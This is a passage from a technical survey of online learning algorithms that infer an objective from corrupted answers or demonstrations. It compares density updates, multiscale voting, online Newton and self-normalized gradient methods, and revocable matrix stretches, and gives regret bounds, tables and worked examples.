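| 1 (false) | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.444 | 0.156 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.163 | 0.556 | 0.044 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.131 | 0.704 | 0.104 | 2.53 |
| 6 | 0.484 | 0.116 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 3.80 |
| 7 | 0.492 | 0.108 | 0.506 | 0.094 | 5.70 |
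| 8 | 0.496 | 0.104 | 0.583 | 0.017 | 8.54 |

As in the example of the two routes, the halving learner can never guess above 0.5 again and loses more than 0.1 in every later round. The density learner's guess passes 0.5 in round 4. It still swings between 0.70 and 0.51 for a while, because values far from 0.60 keep some weight, but the swings shrink as the density at 0.60 grows.

The density method learns more slowly from honest answers. Each one multiplies the density at the true value by 1.5 instead of 2, so reaching a given density takes about 1.7 times as many answers.

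### Several features and the window

With several features, each candidate w predicts the value ⟨w, x⟩ for a flat with features x. The first version of the method tries to guess within a tolerance ε. It has a loss of 1 when it misses by more than ε and no loss otherwise, which is called the ε-ball loss. The density starts out uniform over the unit ball, and each round has these steps:

1. Guess a number y such that the candidates predicting at least y + ε/2 have the same total weight as those predicting at most y − ε/2.
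2. If the answer is "higher", multiply the density by 3/2 where the prediction is at least y + ε/2 and by 1/2 where it is at most y − ε/2. If the answer is "lower", swap the two factors.
3. Leave the density unchanged where the prediction is within ε/2 of y.

Without the unchanged window, a guess very close to the true value would put some of the candidates closest to w* on the wrong side, and even an honest answer would halve their density.

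The proof follows the total weight of the candidates within a distance of ε/2 from w*. Their predictions differ from the true value by at most ε/2, so only three things can happen to this weight:

- If the answer is honest and the guess misses by more than ε, all these candidates are on the favoured side and outside the window. Their weight grows by a factor of 3/2.
- If the answer is honest and the guess is within ε, these candidates are in the window or on the favoured side. Their weight does not fall.
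- If the answer is false, their weight falls by half at most.

After C false answers and L honest rounds with a loss, the weight is therefore at least (3/2)^L × (1/2)^C times its starting value, which is at least (ε/4)^d. The weight can't exceed 1, the total weight of all candidates, so taking logarithms gives L ≤ 1.71·C + 2.47·d·ln(4/ε). The false rounds can add up to C to the loss, so the total loss is of order C + d log(1/ε).

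For ten features and a tolerance of 0.01, the learner has at most 148 losses if every answer is honest and 191 if 16 are false. Each false answer raises this limit by at most 2.7, however much the learner has already learned. A false answer only halves the weight near w*, and two honest rounds with a loss are enough to restore it, whereas a restart discards everything the learner has inferred.

The learner doesn't need the value of C, because C appears only in the proof. Unlike Krishnamurthy and colleagues' counting rule, the density method has no tolerance to set, and it uses the same factors whether C is 0 or 1,000.

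### The number and the size of false answers

Computing the median is slow when the number of features d is large, because each past guess cuts the unit ball along the edges of its window. After T rounds, the density can have a different value in each of about T^d regions. A second version, for the absolute loss, avoids this problem.

This version uses the density's centre of gravity p as its estimate and guesses ⟨p, x⟩. It multiplies the density at each candidate w by 1 + ⟨w − p, x⟩/6 after the answer "higher" and by 1 − ⟨w − p, x⟩/6 after "lower". If a candidate predicts 0.3 more than the guess, the density there is multiplied by 1.05 after "higher" and 0.95 after "lower". The total weight stays at 1 because p is the density's mean, so ⟨w − p, x⟩ averages to zero. The density also stays log-concave (its logarithm never curves upwards), so random walks can approximate its centre of gravity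 in time polynomial in d and T.

If the guess misses by ℓ, an honest answer multiplies the density at w* by 1 + ℓ/6 and a false one by 1 − ℓ/6. A false answer near the true value therefore lowers this density only slightly, and the bound depends on the total size of the corruption rather than the number of false answers.

The size of a corruption is how far the adversary shifts the flat's value before the renter answers. If a flat is worth 0.60 and the guess is 0.50, a false "lower" requires a shift of at least 0.10. Let S be the sum of these shifts over all rounds. The total absolute loss is of order S + d log T, where the log T factor comes from tracking the weight of the hypotheses within about 1/T of w*.

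Suppose 10,000 renters hesitate slightly, which shifts each value by 0.001. Then C may be as high as 10,000, but S is 10. If ten bots instead shift the value by 1 each, C and S are both 10. The bound on the absolute loss is the same in both cases. The bound on the ε-ball loss depends on C, so it is far worse in the first case.

The difference matters because small hesitations are common. If each of a million rounds has a shift of 0.001, S is 1,000, so the density method's bound is still informative. With ten features, a million rounds and 16 false answers with shifts of at most 1, the bound is about 154 with constants set to one. Even the tighter bound that Cai and colleagues quote for the layers of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is about 2.6 million for this loss.

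These bounds don't carry over to the pricing loss, for which even a slight overestimate is costly. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* therefore uses the density to choose prices only while its batches of evidence are incomplete. By the argument above, at most order C + d log T of these prices are far from the true value. The method treats the resulting records as if they were false, so it needs more batches, and filling them accounts for the d² log T in its bound.

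### The same update for picks

The second version also works for a learner that recommends actions and observes picks. Cai and colleagues describe the reduction behind this, in which the difference between the pick and the recommendation plays the part of the renter's answer. The learner uses the centre of gravity as its estimate ŵ_t, recommends the best action x̂_t under it, and after the pick x_t multiplies the density at each w by

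1 + ⟨w − ŵ_t, x_t − x̂_t⟩/12.

If the weights and actions are in the unit ball, this factor is always positive. After an honest pick, the density at w* is multiplied by at least 1 plus one twelfth of the value lost, because the recommendation scores at least as high as the pick under ŵ_t. A false pick multiplies the density by at least 5/6. Regret against the optimal actions is therefore of order C + d log T, even when C is unknown. The gradient method of Sakaue and colleagues already had a guarantee of this order and is faster, but neither method removes the log T factor.

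### Voting on actions

A bound that doesn't depend on T requires another way to use the demonstrator's picks. When the demonstrator picks something other than the recommendation, the learner never finds out whether the recommendation was just as good. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* for questions with several correct answers, such as a maths problem with many valid solutions.

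The learner has a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which specifies the correct answers to every question. If it deletes the hypotheses that reject a demonstrated answer and then follows the majority of the rest, a mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis, because most of them may accept the demonstrated answer. With 1,024 hypotheses, this learner can make 511 mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues reduce the limit to log₂ N, or ten mistakes, by also doubling the weight of every hypothesis that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's. The learner always gives the answer with the most weight behind it, so the hypotheses that accept only the demonstrated answer have no more weight than those that accept only the learner's. Doubling the first group and deleting the second therefore can't increase the total weight. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true hypothesis, which can't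 exceed the total, so there are at most log₂ N mistakes.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends this rule to objective vectors, of which there are infinitely many. The method covers the space of objectives with increasingly fine grids and turns each grid point into a test. A test accepts an action if it scores nearly as well under that point's objective as the best action on the menu. Tests on finer grids allow a smaller gap from the best action.

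Losses here and below are fractions of the largest possible loss in one round. At level j, the grid is fine enough to contain an objective that gives every action a loss within 2^(−j−1) of its loss under w*, and a test accepts losses up to the same amount. The test closest to w* therefore accepts every optimal pick. It accepts the recommendation only if the true loss is at most 2^(−j), so its weight doubles whenever the loss is larger.

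All levels vote together, and level j starts with a share 2^(−j) of the total weight. If the level has N_j tests, a test on it can double at most log₂ N_j + j times before its weight exceeds the total, so this is the largest possible number of rounds with a loss above 2^(−j). For ten features and weights in a ball, the limits are:

| Loss above | Most rounds | Most it adds to the total loss |
|---|---|---|
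| 1/2 | 36 | 18.4 |
| 1/4 | 47 | 12.0 |
| 1/8 | 58 | 7.4 |
| 1/16 | 69 | 4.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 135 | 0.1 |

The last column multiplies each limit, before rounding down, by the loss in the first column. A round with a loss of 0.3 counts towards the row for 1/4 and every row below it, and 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, which is more than 0.3. The limits rise by 11 per level while the losses halve, so the column has a finite sum of about 47.9. In the unit ball one round can lose up to 2, so total regret is at most 96 for ten features on finite menus, however long the run. In general the bound is of order d.

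A single grid cannot achieve this, because losses below its tolerance may recur in every round. Even the best tolerance for a run of T rounds still leaves d log T. Running a separate learner on each grid doesn't help either, because the learners may recommend different actions and the proof requires one recommendation that wins the combined vote.

Dewasurendra tested this on 12 simulated objectives with two features. In each of 512 rounds, an adversary selected the menu on which the learner would lose most from a fixed set of difficult menus. None of the choices from the menus were corrupted.

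| Learner | Number of tests | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| All levels in one vote | 6,427 | 2.07 |
| Tolerance 1/4 only | 13 | 88.92 |
| Tolerance 1/32 only | 101 | 21.32 |
| Best single tolerance, chosen afterwards | 1,609 or 3,217 | 2.00 |

The combined vote did almost as well as the best single tolerance, without knowing which one that was.

### When the demonstrator's picks are not optimal

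The version with a bound of 96 deletes tests, so it has the same weakness as a knowledge set. A single false pick can remove the tests closest to w* at every level. Dewasurendra's soft version, like a similar one by Joshi and colleagues, changes the weights by factors that depend on a number γ between 0 and 1:

| Test accepts | Exact version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| both actions | unchanged | unchanged |
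| only the pick | × 2 | × (1 + γ) |
| only the recommendation | deleted | × (1 − γ) |
| neither | deleted | × (1 − γ²) |

The total weight still can't grow, since the recommendation has at least as much support as the pick. The tests are also more tolerant, so the test closest to w* rejects a pick only if the pick's loss is large enough to matter at that level. Each rejection lowers that test's weight by a fixed factor, but later mistakes by the learner can reverse the reduction.

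The total loss against the optimal actions is then of order D + d, where D is the demonstrator's cumulative suboptimality. For γ = 1/4 and ten features in the unit ball, Dewasurendra's formula gives about 334 + 7.7·D. The learner doesn't need to know D, but if the demonstrator is perfect, the guarantee is 3.5 times weaker than the exact version's.

For the commuter who loses 0.0001 on each of 10,000 trips, D is 1, so these errors add only 7.7 to the bound, the same amount as a single altered record with a loss of 1.

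Dewasurendra can also reduce the factor 7.7 to 1 + η, for any η between 0 and 1, by using finer grids and smaller weight changes, but the term for the number of features then grows at least in proportion to 1/η. A small η is therefore worthwhile only if the demonstrator loses a lot, and the user must choose η without knowing D.

A second experiment used film ratings by ten users of the website MovieLens. Dewasurendra fitted a model of each user's taste and hid two of its weights from the learner. In each of 256 rounds, the menu had ten films, and the recorded pick was the one the user had rated highest. According to the fitted model, the average user's total loss was 14.82 with these picks, 3.53 with the soft version and 7.74 with a proper learner. The soft version lost less than the picks did for all ten users, and less than the proper learner did for seven of them.

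A learner can thus do better than the demonstrator it observes, at least by the standard of a fixed objective. But the fitted model defines what counts as an error, so choosing a film the user loved is an error if the model gives that film a low score. The experiment doesn't show that users would prefer the learner's recommendations to their own favourites.

### Why a round takes so long

The finest grid needs a spacing of about 1/T in each of d directions to cover losses down to 1/T, so it needs about T^d points. With ten features and only 1,000 rounds, the finest grid can have about 10^38 tests under Dewasurendra's formula. The learner has to evaluate all of them to find the winner of the vote, then update their weights.

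A large menu also makes the vote's winner harder to find. A proper learner can use a standard solver to find the best action for its estimate, but the vote has no such simple form. Its winner also may not be the best action for any plausible objective. Suppose a fast route has features (1, 0), a quiet one (0, 1) and a compromise (0.45, 0.45). One test gives speed a weight of 0.7 and quiet 0.3, another does the opposite, and both accept any route with a loss of at most 0.25. The compromise wins because both tests accept it, while each of the other routes is accepted by only one. But for any positive weights on speed and quiet, one of the other routes is better than the compromise, so the vote doesn't provide an estimate of w*.

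The method is practical when the objective has only one unknown quantity. In the MovieLens experiment, this was the direction of two weights whose combined size was known. Each user needed 4,810 tests, and the whole experiment took 1.6 seconds to compute. With more features, Cai and colleagues' gradient method achieves a bound of order d using about d² arithmetic operations and one linear optimization per round.

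## Gradient methods that absorb bad choices, and when they must know the budget

Dewasurendra's vote is slow because it keeps a weight for every hypothesis. Gradient methods keep a single estimate of w* and move it a little whenever the demonstrator's pick differs from the recommendation. A false pick moves the estimate one step the wrong way, but it doesn't rule out w*. How quickly the steps shrink determines whether later steps can make up for it.

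### From picks to directions

Let δ_t = x_t − x̂_t be the difference between the pick and the recommendation. The recommendation is the best action under the estimate ŵ_t, so ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≤ 0. If the pick is at least as good as the recommendation for the demonstrator, then ⟨w*, δ_t⟩ ≥ 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

⟨w* − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≥ 0.

So the angle between δ_t and the direction from the estimate to w* is at most 90 degrees. When the inequality is strict, a small enough step along δ_t brings the estimate closer to w*.

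Suppose the driver's true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for quiet, and the learner's estimate is (0.4, 0.6). The menu offers a fast route with features (0.5, 0) and a quiet one with (0, 0.5). The learner recommends the quiet route, the driver takes the fast one, and δ is (0.5, −0.5). Adding 0.2 times δ changes the estimate to (0.5, 0.5), which halves its distance from the true weights. If the estimate had been correct and the record had falsely shown the driver taking the quiet route, a step of the same length would have moved the estimate away from the true weights.

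The pick doesn't have to be optimal, so Cai and colleagues' corruption measure counts only picks worse than the recommendation. A mediocre demonstrator is therefore a bigger problem for a good learner than for a poor one. They give the example of a medical resident learning from an attending physician. If three treatments are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the attending chooses the one worth 0.7, that choice still helps a resident who recommended the worst treatment but can mislead one who recommended the best.

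### The online Newton step

Bärmann and colleagues used gradient descent, which adds a multiple of δ_t to the estimate and has regret of order √T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) use the online Newton step instead. This method keeps a matrix A, which starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by δ_tδ_tᵀ each round, and moves the estimate along A⁻¹δ_t. The steps are shorter in directions that have come up often than in new ones. If a step takes the estimate outside the allowed region, such as the unit ball, the method projects it back.

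Let r_t = ⟨w* − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩. As in the √T proof, it is enough to bound the sum of these terms. For a learning rate η, the online Newton step guarantees

Σ r_t ≤ η Σ r_t² + K/η,

where K is of order d log T. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes and we scale the problem so that no r_t exceeds 1, every r_t lies between 0 and 1 and r_t² is at most r_t. With η = 1/2, the first term on the right is then at most half of the left-hand side, so the sum is at most 4K.

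### Why one learning rate is not enough

A bad pick can make r_t negative, but never by more than the value that the demonstrator lost in that round. So r_t² is at most r_t plus twice that loss, and over all rounds Σ r_t² is at most Σ r_t + 2D, where D is the cumulative suboptimality. For any η up to 1/2, the guarantee becomes

Σ r_t ≤ 2K/η + 4ηD.

With ten features, a million rounds and constants set to one, K is about 138:

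| Learning rate η | D = 0 | D = 1,000 | D = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 553 | 2,553 | 200,553 |
| 1/4 | 1,105 | 2,105 | 101,105 |
| 1/32 | 8,842 | 8,967 | 21,342 |

Each column has a different best rate. Choosing η in proportion to √(K/D) gives a bound that grows only as √D, but this requires knowing D. With any fixed rate, the bound grows in proportion to D.

Sakaue and colleagues solve this with MetaGrad, a general method by Tim van Erven and colleagues that runs copies of the online Newton step with rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Since D is at most T, no rate much below 1/√T is useful, so about ten copies are enough for a million rounds. Each copy receives every pick, whereas the copies in contextual pricing each receive only part of the data.

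Each copy has a credit, and the learner's estimate is an average of the copies' estimates, each weighted by the copy's credit times its learning rate η. After a pick, the learner computes how far each copy's estimate scores the pick above the recommendation, and subtracts the same difference under its own estimate to get m. It then multiplies the copy's credit by exp(ηm − η²m²), which is at most 1 + ηm. The weights in the average make the credit-weighted sum of ηm zero, so the total credit never grows.

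No copy's credit can exceed the total, so no copy, including the one whose rate suits D, can do much better than the combined estimate. Combining the copies adds only a term of order (log log T)/η, and the result is the bound of order d log T + √(D · d log T) that Sakaue and colleagues prove for regret against observed actions.

### Removing the projection

Sakaue gets the same bound from a single learner. Doubling the estimate changes no recommendation, so there is no need to keep it inside a ball. The projection-free learner only keeps two running sums:

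A_t = λI + Σ δ_sδ_sᵀ and ŵ_{t+1} = A_t⁻¹ Σ δ_s, with both sums over s = 1, …, t.

This is the ridge regression formula. The estimate brings the value of every difference δ_s as close to 1 as possible, with a penalty λ on large weights.

We can try this on the fast and quiet routes from the beginning, where the true p is 0.6 and the first pick is false. The first two menus are the same as before. After that, each θ lies between the learner's p and 0.6, very close to the learner's p, where the learner's loss is nearly as large as it can be. The table uses λ = 1.

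| Round | θ | Learner's p | Recommended | Recorded pick | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none (a tie) | fast | quiet (false) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | none (negative weight on speed) | quiet | fast | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | quiet | fast | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.91 | fast | quiet | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.518 | quiet | fast | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.668 | fast | quiet | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.536 | quiet | fast | 0.06 |
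| 8 | 0.63 | 0.636 | fast | quiet | 0.03 |

The false pick stays in both sums for good, but the honest picks soon outweigh it.

The proof shows why no learning rate has to match D. Let H be a bound of order d log T on how much the matrix A can grow, and suppose again that no round loses more than 1. The regret is ⟨w*, Σ δ_s⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by a product of two factors. One depends only on the learner's sums, and its square is at most H for any picks at all, because every recommendation is optimal under the learner's own estimate. The square of the other is λ‖w*‖² + Σ ⟨w*, δ_t⟩². Bad picks enter the proof only here, and by the same reasoning as before, this sum of squares is at most the regret plus 2D. Solving for the regret gives

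R_T ≤ H + ‖w*‖√(λH) + √(2DH).

Dropping the projection also saves time. With 100 features, a standard exact projection takes on the order of a million operations per round, compared with 10,000 for the rest of the update. In Sakaue's experiments, the new method was faster than the online Newton step and had lower regret.

The bounds for both methods still contain a factor of log T. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, Sakaue (2026) removes this factor by mixing several learners that can undo old updates, and gets a bound of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D in the unit ball.

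### Steps with a finite total

Cai and colleagues removed log T for honest picks by changing how fast the steps shrink. They scale each difference to length 1, v_t = δ_t/‖δ_t‖, and skip rounds in which the pick matches the recommendation. The estimate starts at zero and the matrix H_1 is the identity. Each round then has three updates:

1. s_t = √(v_tᵀ H_t⁻¹ v_t)
2. H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t) v_tv_tᵀ
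3. ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + α H_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t

The matrix H measures how thoroughly the learner has explored each direction, and s_t is close to 1 for a new direction and close to 0 for a well-explored one. Dividing by s_t in the second line, called self-normalization, makes H grow faster in well-explored directions, so the steps there shrink faster.

From here on, let r_t = ⟨w* − ŵ_t, v_t⟩. If the actions lie in the unit ball, no difference is longer than 2, so the regret is at most 2 Σ r_t. The proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w*, measured with the current matrix:

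q_t = (ŵ_t − w*)ᵀ H_t (ŵ_t − w*).

As long as τ√q_t ≤ α, this distance satisfies

q_{t+1} ≤ q_t − α r_t + α² s_t².

The step lowers the squared distance by 2αr_t, apart from an overshoot of at most α²s_t². But the larger matrix gives more weight to any distance left along v_t, which adds τr_t²/s_t. The condition on q_t keeps this addition below αr_t, so at least half of the 2αr_t reduction remains.

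Summing over the rounds gives α Σ r_t ≤ q_1 + α² Σ s_t², so it remains to bound Σ s_t². Cai and colleagues use the trace of H_t^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√h over the eigenvalues h of H_t. This trace starts at d, is never negative, and falls by at least τs_t²/4 in every round. Therefore, Σ s_t² is at most 4d/τ for any number of rounds.

If w* lies in the unit ball, then with α = 1/(2√3·d) and τ = 1/(6d), q_1 is at most 1 and α² Σ s_t² is at most 2. This gives Σ r_t ≤ 6√3·d, which is less than 11d. The regret is at most twice that bound, 12√3·d, or about 208 for ten features.

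With one feature, it is easy to see what self-normalization does. H is then a single number h, and s_t² = 1/h. Without self-normalization, h grows by τ in each round, so s_t² shrinks like 1/t and its sum grows like log T. With self-normalization, h grows by τ√h. This means that √h grows by about τ/2 per round and h grows like t², so s_t² shrinks like 1/t² and its sum never exceeds a fixed limit of about 2/τ. For τ = 1/6, the sums are:

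| Rounds | Σ s_t², plain update | Σ s_t², self-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 73 | 13 |

Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result and its full proof from a single prompt. Cai and colleagues checked the proof and worked out further applications.

### A budget for misleading directions

For the corrupted case, Cai and colleagues study a more general game in which an adversary directly chooses the direction v_t after seeing the estimate. An honest direction has r_t ≥ 0. Let V be the total amount by which r_t falls below 0 over all rounds, so a round with r_t = −0.3 adds 0.3 to V.

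The algorithm stays the same, and the distance inequality needs only one new term. A misleading direction can raise q_t by up to 3α times its violation, where 2α comes from stepping the wrong way and up to α comes from the larger matrix. The bound on Σ s_t² doesn't change, because it holds for any sequence of directions.

The proof still requires q_t to stay below 3, or the distance inequality may fail. The starting distance uses up 1 of this allowance and the normal overshoot another 1, which leaves 1 for corruption, so 3αV must be at most 1. The learner therefore needs an upper bound on V, and when w* lies in the unit ball it sets

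α = min{1/(4√3·d), 1/(3V)} and τ = α/√3,

using that upper bound for V. The sum of the positive r_t is then at most 14d + 6V for every T. If w* can have length up to R, the bound is 14dR + 6V, or 14dR + 6C in the notation of Cai and colleagues.

Small amounts of corruption don't affect the step size. The first term in the minimum is the smaller one until V reaches about 2.3d, so a learner with half the original step size tolerates corruption of order d without knowing anything about V. For ten features, this covers any V up to 23. Beyond that, the user must enter a budget, and the proof gives these bounds on the sum of the positive r_t:

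| Budget entered | Step size α | Bound if V = 0 | Bound if V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 23 | 1/69 | 139 | 199 |
| 100 | 1/300 | 369 | 429 |
| 1,000 | 1/3,000 | 3,069 | 3,129 |

Setting a cautiously high budget slows the learner. The estimate moves by at most α per round, so with a budget of 1,000 it takes at least 3,000 rounds to cover a distance of 1, even if none of the directions are corrupted.

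The learner's step sizes also depend on the number of features, but it can adapt to this as it runs. If the directions only ever span k of the d dimensions, steps suited to k would be better. The learner can count the dimensions it has encountered, so it starts with a guess of 1. Whenever the count reaches the guess, it doubles the guess and restarts. In the uncorrupted case, this gives regret of at most 84k. The learner can't adapt to V in the same way because it never finds out which directions were misleading.

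### How the estimate gets stuck

The finite sum that removes log T also limits how far the estimate can move. In a single direction, the limit is about 2α/τ, or about 3.5 for the choices above. Smaller steps don't change this limit, because τ shrinks along with α, but they do increase the number of misleading answers needed to reach it.

Suppose there are ten features, w* is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the others, and the learner uses the step size 1/69. The adversary answers "−1 in the first direction" for 300 rounds, which pushes the estimate to about −1.92. Every later answer is honest, but the steps are now so short that all the remaining ones together can move the estimate by at most 1.54, so it never gets past −0.38. r_t is therefore at least 1.38 in every later round, and the total loss grows in proportion to T.

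In this example V is about 665. If the user had entered this budget, the same 300 answers would have moved the estimate by only 0.14, using up little of the distance it can travel. But for any fixed step size, a large enough V causes the same failure, and Cai and colleagues conclude that no schedule of step sizes can prevent it. The plain update avoids this failure because its steps have infinite total length, but this also adds a log T to its regret bound. Gupta and colleagues avoid the trade-off by undoing old updates, so that the steps can become longer again.

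### Picks cannot push the estimate this far

The stalled learner received directions that no pick could have produced. Once its estimate was negative, the adversary kept pushing it further negative. A learner that updates from picks recommends the action its estimate favours, so a false pick of that action doesn't move the estimate. For example, if the menu is +1 or −1 in the first direction and the estimate is negative, the learner recommends −1, and a false pick of −1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

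The inequality ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≤ 0 holds on any menu, even for false picks, because it depends only on how the learner chooses its recommendation. Since only the direction of w* matters as well, the learner can learn from picks without knowing the budget. Cai and colleagues don't use this inequality in their theorem on corruption.

To see why, first replace the unit vector v_t with half the difference, δ_t/2. The proofs only need vectors of length at most 1, so the same bounds hold. Scaling to length 1 can greatly exaggerate small mistakes. If two routes differ by 0.001 and the driver takes the slightly worse one, the value lost is at most 0.001, but the violation for the unit vector can be as large as 1. With δ_t/2, the violation is at most half the shortfall, meaning the value lost by taking the pick instead of the recommendation. Let F be the sum of these shortfalls, which is at most D.

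Since the length of w* doesn't matter, the proof can measure the distance from the estimate to c·w* instead, for any c between 0 and 1. Since ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≤ 0, we have

⟨c·w* − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≥ c⟨w*, δ_t⟩.

A false pick therefore violates the inequality for c·w* by at most c times its shortfall. If F is large, we can choose c small enough to keep the total violation within the 2.3d that the learner already tolerates. The existing proof then bounds the sum of the positive c⟨w*, δ_t⟩ by a multiple of d. Dividing by c bounds the sum of the positive ⟨w*, δ_t⟩ by a multiple of F.

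The regret is at most 28d + 8F against observed actions and at most 28d + 9D against optimal actions. The learner never uses c, F or D, and sets α = 1/(4√3·d) in every case. For ten features, the second bound is 280 + 9D, which is close to the 334 + 7.7·D of Dewasurendra's soft version, but this learner is far faster than the soft version.

For an algorithm that learns from choices, setting a large budget is therefore worse than setting none. The budget is still necessary when the estimate's position matters as well as its direction. Cai and colleagues give the example of minimizing a convex function from the directions of its slopes. If the minimum is at 1 and false slopes leave the estimate stuck at −0.38, rescaling the estimate doesn't help, because the result is judged by the function's value at −0.38.

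## Undoing old updates so that the amount of corruption need not be known

The matrix H in Cai and colleagues' method only grows, so the learner's steps only get shorter. This is why a long enough run of false directions leaves the estimate stuck. It also raises the regret when every answer is honest. To keep the steps from shrinking too fast, the method adds to H in small amounts and takes small steps, and its regret is of order d, while the lower bound in the unit ball is √d.

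*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) was the first to reach regret of order √d. The method compares pairs of actions at several levels of accuracy and draws its recommendation at random from a list. Its expected regret is at most 2²¹·√d, or about two million times √d, so it improves on the guarantee of Cai and colleagues only when there are more than ten billion features. A single round can require (dT)^O(d) linear optimizations, and the proof assumes that every pick is optimal. The result settled what regret is possible, but Sakaue left open whether a polynomial-time learner could achieve it.

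Gupta and colleagues answered that question in October 2026 with *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. They start from the method of Cai and colleagues and let the learner remove an old addition to H once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the learner made that addition. The steps can then lengthen again. This gives regret of order √d and removes the need to know the amount of corruption.

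### One round in the plane

Gupta and colleagues call each addition to H a stretch. A stretch along a direction shortens later steps along that direction. Each stretch has a slab, a strip centred on where the estimate was when the learner added the stretch. Once the estimate reaches the edge of the slab, the learner permanently revokes the stretch.

Suppose there are two features and two active stretches, one with weight 1 along the first axis and one with weight 3 along the second. H is the identity plus these stretches, so its diagonal entries are 2 and 4. The new direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the estimate moves with velocity H⁻¹v for one unit of time. At the start of the round, the estimate is 0.12 from the edge of each slab.

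| Active stretches | Diagonal of H | Velocity | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2, 4 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 | (0.12, 0.08) |
| second axis only | 1, 4 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.12, 0.04) |
| none | 1, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |

The path turns twice and covers (0.48, 0.44) in total. If both stretches had stayed active for the whole round, the estimate would have moved only (0.3, 0.2). The learner then adds a new stretch along v, centred on the estimate's new position.

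A slab is not a knowledge set. It rules out no objective, and w* may lie anywhere inside or outside it.

### Weight, width and path

The estimate starts at zero with no stretches. As in the previous method, each round supplies a direction v_t of length 1, and r_t = ⟨w* − ŵ_t, v_t⟩ is the loss, which is never negative if the answer is honest. Let R be an upper bound on the length of w*. The learner uses α = R/(3√d) and does the following:

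1. It moves the estimate with velocity H⁻¹v_t for a time α. Whenever the path reaches the edge of a slab, the learner deletes that stretch from H and continues with the new velocity.
2. It computes s_t² = v_tᵀH⁻¹v_t from the matrix that remains.
3. It adds a stretch γ_t v_tv_tᵀ to H, with weight γ_t = 1/(8s_t²). The slab extends 4αs_t² to either side of the new estimate along v_t.

In a well-explored direction, s_t² is small, so the new stretch has a large weight and its slab is narrow. The weight times the half-width is always α/2, and the proof relies on this. The learner can compute all these quantities without knowing w* or its own loss.

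With 100 features and R = 1, the first stretch has weight 1/8, compared with 1/600 in Cai and colleagues' method for honest answers. The initial steps are more than eleven times as long.

### How the estimate stalls without revocation

Such heavy stretches would keep the learner from reaching w* if they were permanent. Gupta and colleagues give an example where w* has length R and points along the first axis, and every answer is honest and gives the direction (1, 0, …, 0). Each stretch multiplies the first entry of H by 9/8, so each step is 8/9 as long as the one before, and the steps add up to at most 9α, which is 3R/√d. With 100 features and R = 1, the estimate never gets past 0.3, so the learner loses at least 0.7 in every round.

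With revocation, the learner removes the first stretch in round 7. After that, it removes old stretches about as fast as it adds new ones, and its steps settle at roughly half of α. The estimate passes 0.3 in round 16 and reaches w* after about 60 rounds, with a total loss of just under 30.

### The proof as a ledger

The proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w*, measured with the current H. Three kinds of events change it:

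- **Moving the estimate** changes it by at most −2αr_t + α²s_t².
- **Adding a stretch** increases it by γ_t times the square of the distance still left to w* along v_t. This is a penalty for making H larger.
- **Revoking the stretch** reduces it by γ_t times the square of the distance left at that moment. This is a refund.

Let ξ be the distance that the estimate moves along v_t in round t, which is at most αs_t². Let Δ be its displacement along v_t between the creation of the stretch and its revocation. The penalty is γ_t(r_t − ξ)² and the refund is γ_t(r_t − ξ − Δ)², so the difference is

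2γ_tΔr_t − γ_tΔ(Δ + 2ξ).

The squares of r_t cancel. Cai and colleagues' learner never recovers any of its penalty, which grows with the square of the loss, so it can handle only light stretches.

For example, let α and s_t be 1, so that the stretch has weight 1/8 and a half-width of 4. If the loss is 6 and the estimate moves 1 along v_t, a distance of 5 remains. The estimate can leave the slab on the side nearer to w* or on the far side:

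| Entry | Leaves 4 nearer to w* | Leaves 4 farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Move | −11 | −11 |
| Penalty, 5²/8 | +3.125 | +3.125 |
| Refund, 1²/8 or 9²/8 | −0.125 | −10.125 |
| Total | −8 | −18 |

In both cases the squared distance falls by more than the loss of 6.

This holds for every revoked stretch. At the edge of the slab, Δ is exactly 4αs_t² in one direction or the other. Since γ_t times the half-width is α/2, the term 2γ_tΔr_t is at most αr_t, so it cancels at most half of the 2αr_t gained by moving. The other part of the refund is at least α²s_t², which is enough to offset the remaining loss from the move. The round therefore contributes at most −αr_t.

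Some stretches are still active at the end of the run. We can analyze them as if the learner revoked them then, but the estimate may not have moved far enough for a full offset. Each round in these stretches contributes at most −αr_t + (9/8)α²s_t².

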